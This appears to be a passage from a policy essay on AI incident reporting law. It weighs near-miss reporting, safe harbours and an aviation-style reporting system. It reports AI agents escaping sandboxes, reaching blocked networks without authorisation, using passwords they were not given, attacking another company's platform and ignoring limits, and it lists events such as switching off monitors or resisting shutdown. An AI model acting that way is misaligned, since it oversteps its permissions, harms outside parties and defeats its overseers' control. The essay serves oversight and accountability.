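If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an authority could have learned of the failed attempt of 8 May two months before the July breakout. It could then have asked whether other agents had tried the same thing. Some had succeeded by 26 May. Hoefer says near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. Other high-risk industries look for near misses as part of their monitoring, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for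 AI.

Reportable incidents are hard to define in a way that people can apply quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have resulted in real-world harm but did not. That covers almost any mistake by an agent with internet access that happens to cause no harm. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for a related reason. A developer has to report deception, for example, but often nobody can tell whether a model deceived anyone until after an investigation, which the report is supposed to help start.

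Legislators could avoid this problem by listing events that security staff can recognise in a log, such as an agent trying to reach a network that its operator meant to block, using a password nobody gave it, or switching off a monitor. Staff would not have to decide what the agent intended or how bad the outcome might have been. Both of OpenAI's May events would have qualified. The agents in AISI's tests had permission to use the internet, so the list would also need to include unapproved contact with outsiders to cover those cases.

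A list like this would produce many reports. If one run in 1,000 included a blocked attempt to reach the internet, a developer with a million runs a week would have 1,000 near misses to report, most of them alike. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports. A developer could send a monthly count of familiar attempts and a separate report on any new kind of attempt or any that succeeded. If the monthly count included the total number of runs, it would also show how often familiar attempts occur, which public collections can't show because they lack that total.

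If companies must report any incident they discover, they have a reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena make this point about risk assessments, which a company can skip or do badly if the law sets no minimum standard. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and had to explain what it found, while a competitor that never searched would have nothing to report. A law requiring companies to report near misses would therefore need minimum standards for monitoring as well as GovAI's rules on keeping data.

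### Training, evaluation and internal use

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, describes a gap in US law. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry-specific rule.

This gap matters because developers are usually the first to use their own models. Arnold and Llerena expect a company's internal models to be more capable than its public products most of the time, and often to run with fewer safeguards. They also think the difference could grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. A law that applies only after a model's release would then miss the more capable models.

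A bill by Congressman Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closer to what GovAI wants. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most capable models would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce. Reportable events include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if nobody is hurt. For the most serious events, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

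An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet use around 26 May. Moran's deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by early June, about five weeks before the July breakout, but only if OpenAI had recognised the behaviour as an attempt to evade oversight.

The main argument against requiring reports on tests is that testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. If a red-team test makes an agent attack a simulated network, the authority would learn from a report only that the test worked. A sensible rule would exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment and cover behaviour that escapes it or interferes with the controls around it. Developers could then keep running harsh tests without reporting each one.

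### The case for lighter duties

The US administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" (ITWeb). He described the September accord as corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, told an interviewer that he wanted "candid and comprehensive" talks between companies and the government that would not hold developers back (MeriTalk). But he has also said the Force is considering compulsory reporting, so the administration has not settled on one view.

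Anthropic wants a federal law with a high threshold for reporting. Under its draft bill, an independent evaluator would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Anthropic called these "sensible policies" in a statement quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

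Probably none of the known incidents of 2026 would have met that threshold. In fairness to Anthropic, the same threshold also determines when the government can go to court to stop a model, and a high threshold makes sense there. Sending a short report is much less of a burden than withdrawing a product, so there is little reason to use the same threshold for both.

Some supporters of incident reporting also prefer a voluntary system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues that the government could collect good data by encouraging voluntary reports of serious risks, while preserving valuable uses of AI. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national database that companies could report to. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) names the Center for Data Innovation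 and the Federation of American Scientists among the idea's supporters.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI safety and security, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The agreement also treats models mainly as targets that someone might break into or manipulate. An agent that broke into another company might count as a worrying capability, but the agreement was not written for that case.

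People who favour lighter duties worry that there will be too many reports, that the reports will contain secrets, and that the rules will soon be out of date. Cal OES raised the first concern when it said that California never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

The second worry is that a detailed account of how an agent got out of a sandbox could help someone attack a similar sandbox. Arnold and Llerena accept that this is a real risk. A law can reduce it by keeping reports confidential, as New York will. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not apply to the reports. The authority would then have to warn other developers whose systems have the same weakness.

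Rules written for today's agents may also be a poor fit for next year's. The reporting laws in force in July 2026 already seemed out of date when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited power to revise the list of reportable events and to remove events once they are well understood.

Good drafting can deal with most of these problems. It is harder to answer the argument that compulsory reports will be less candid.

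### Why companies might write less

A prosecutor could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly let its AI system commit a crime, according to the Reuters explainer. The prosecutor would need evidence of what the staff knew, and OpenAI's account of the June alert could help provide it. Because of this risk, the company's lawyers may prefer less detailed reports in the future.

Fear of lawsuits can also affect what a company collects. According to a post on the AI Incident Database website, many companies gather complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws without calling them "incidents" or "harm". These records serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but a company that labels nothing an "incident" can tell a regulator that it has nothing to report.

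Keeping quiet is also risky, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads people about its product's safety by concealing known weaknesses. Developers kept disclosing incidents in September and October, after prosecutors and senators had begun asking questions. This suggests legal pressure did not stop disclosure altogether, but nobody outside the companies knows which cases they left out or how much detail their lawyers removed.

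### How aviation protects reporters

US aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years by combining compulsory and voluntary reports. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report less serious events and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

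NASA runs the ASRS, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and punishes violations, so a pilot does not have to confess to the agency that could suspend her licence. NASA returns the part of the form with her name on it and keeps no copy, according to a comparison in TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. If the FAA later learns of the violation another way, it waives the fine as long as she broke the rule inadvertently and filed her report within 10 days, but it can still record the violation.

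The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, so an airline that reports a crash to NASA can still be held responsible for it.

NASA has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year, or about 275 a day. An agency with enough trained staff can handle reports on that scale. This bears on the worry that AI agent reports would flood an authority, because Axios's count of episodes under investigation was in the tens of thousands in total. NASA's experience also shows that a large voluntary system can work beside compulsory accident reports. It does not prove that immunity makes people candid, because pilots might send many of these reports without immunity.

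TinyFish compares the ASRS with SAFE, an AI reporting scheme run by an alliance. Reports to SAFE go to the alliance instead of an independent body. SAFE lists removing names as a principle but has not yet put this into practice, and companies that disclose get no formal legal protection. If TinyFish is right, SAFE offers little of what attracts pilots to the ASRS.

### Where the comparison fails

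The ASRS protects people partly by keeping them anonymous, which is easier because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and many of them make the same mistakes. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so their reports would be easier to identify. If a report said that 700 agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models, anyone who followed the news would know it came from OpenAI, even with every name removed.

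Developers also compete with each other. A pilot loses nothing when another airline's pilots learn from her mistake, but a developer's report may reveal how it trains its models or give competitors something to use against it when courting its customers.

Some of the ASRS exclusions would work badly for AI companies. Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026, so it might count as a repeat offender and lose its protection just when its reports were most useful. The exclusion for deliberate violations would also need rewording so that it depends on what the company's staff knew and did, because an agent may knowingly ignore a limit while everyone at the company is trying to enforce it.

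The waiver would protect a developer less than it protects a pilot. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it imposes the fine. A developer may face action from a federal agency, several state attorneys general and private plaintiffs over the same event, and none of them can promise that the others won't act.

The comparison works better for the many companies that use agents. Matias and Zhang note that about half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Thousands of ordinary businesses could have similar accidents with purchasing agents, so removing a company's name from its report would hide its identity. A voluntary, anonymous system like the ASRS seems a good choice for these businesses, but the law will have to rely more on compulsion for the few developers of the most advanced models.

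### Protecting a report without excusing the harm

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts liability, which punishes a company for harm, with immunity, which rewards it for audits and disclosure. Under full immunity, a developer whose agent destroyed a hospital's records could file a prompt report and leave the hospital to pay for the damage.

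A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report. Congress has similarly kept NTSB reports on air accidents out of lawsuits for damages. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 200 chairs using an employee's password on a supplier's website, and the company reports this within a few days. The supplier could still sue and use its own order log, and a court could still obtain the agent's transcript. But the supplier could not use the report as evidence of what the company's engineers had known.

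IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports safe harbours for legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. This would give a company a reason to keep reporting after its first embarrassing incident.

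When a longer report would distract people from stopping an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple first notice and the details later. Moran's bill also lets companies file in good faith and add information later. Protection should depend on sending the first notice promptly, and a company should not lose it because its early explanation was wrong, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were.

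The first notice can be confidential, but the public should eventually get a summary that names the model, the type of failure and the repair. Without a deadline for that summary, a confidential system could leave the public knowing less than it did in 2026, when companies published some incident accounts themselves.

The law also has to say who receives the reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises an independent outside body and distinguishes between compulsory reports by companies, voluntary reports and reports by the public. In aviation, NASA collects reports although it is not the regulator, which is a good argument for separating the two roles. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use if they stay inside an agency without the power to act. The recipient would therefore need authority to warn other companies and to pass serious cases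 to investigators, as NASA does with reports of accidents and crimes.

### The investigations of autumn 2026

Developers had good reason to think about legal protection that autumn. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of his investigation and said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". He also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, as ITWeb reported. Two senators were pressing OpenAI for answers. A few days after the September accord, the FTC took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic news report that relays Bloomberg.

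The administration then appeared to change its approach. In October the Super Intelligence Force had threatened developers who failed to take responsibility, but at its meeting on 12 November, officials urged federal agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Shorouk News reports that they wanted to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

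Other accounts of the meeting describe different beneficiaries. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the relief is for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI. The Reuters report carried by CNA says officials discussed how operators of banks, power networks and other critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. On both accounts, the plan would help a victim such as Hugging Face more than the developer whose agents attacked it.

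The difference matters because a victim that admits to weak defences and a developer that admits to a weak sandbox need different rules. Even under the interpretation most favourable to developers, the relief would only be a request to federal agencies, and it would not stop Bonta's subpoena or a lawsuit by a company whose data an agent had taken.

A safe harbour limited to the report would not have stopped the subpoena either, which is one of its advantages. Bonta could still demand OpenAI's logs and messages and interview its staff. He would lose only the use of the report OpenAI wrote to warn others. Congress would have to pass a law explicitly extending that protection to state courts.

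### Employees and outside testers

Legal protection for companies does little for an engineer who notices that a sandbox is open to the internet. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that agents had internet access for a month might not meet that standard.

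The law also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed that autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with such evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Developers that invite evaluators into the company should give their staff written permission to speak to them, and a law could require this.

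An outside evaluator working under contract may need the developer's consent to publish, so it should at least have a right to report a control incident to an authority without that consent. Anthropic's draft bill would go further and require such reports in the most serious cases. Researchers who test a public product without an invitation could still be sued, so Longpre and colleagues want developers to protect good-faith research.

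Testers can also cause incidents, as AISI and Irregular did. A commercial tester that admits to a faulty test environment may lose its clients, and those clients may sue. The same narrow protection should apply to a tester that promptly warns everyone affected, because other developers may be using the same environment.
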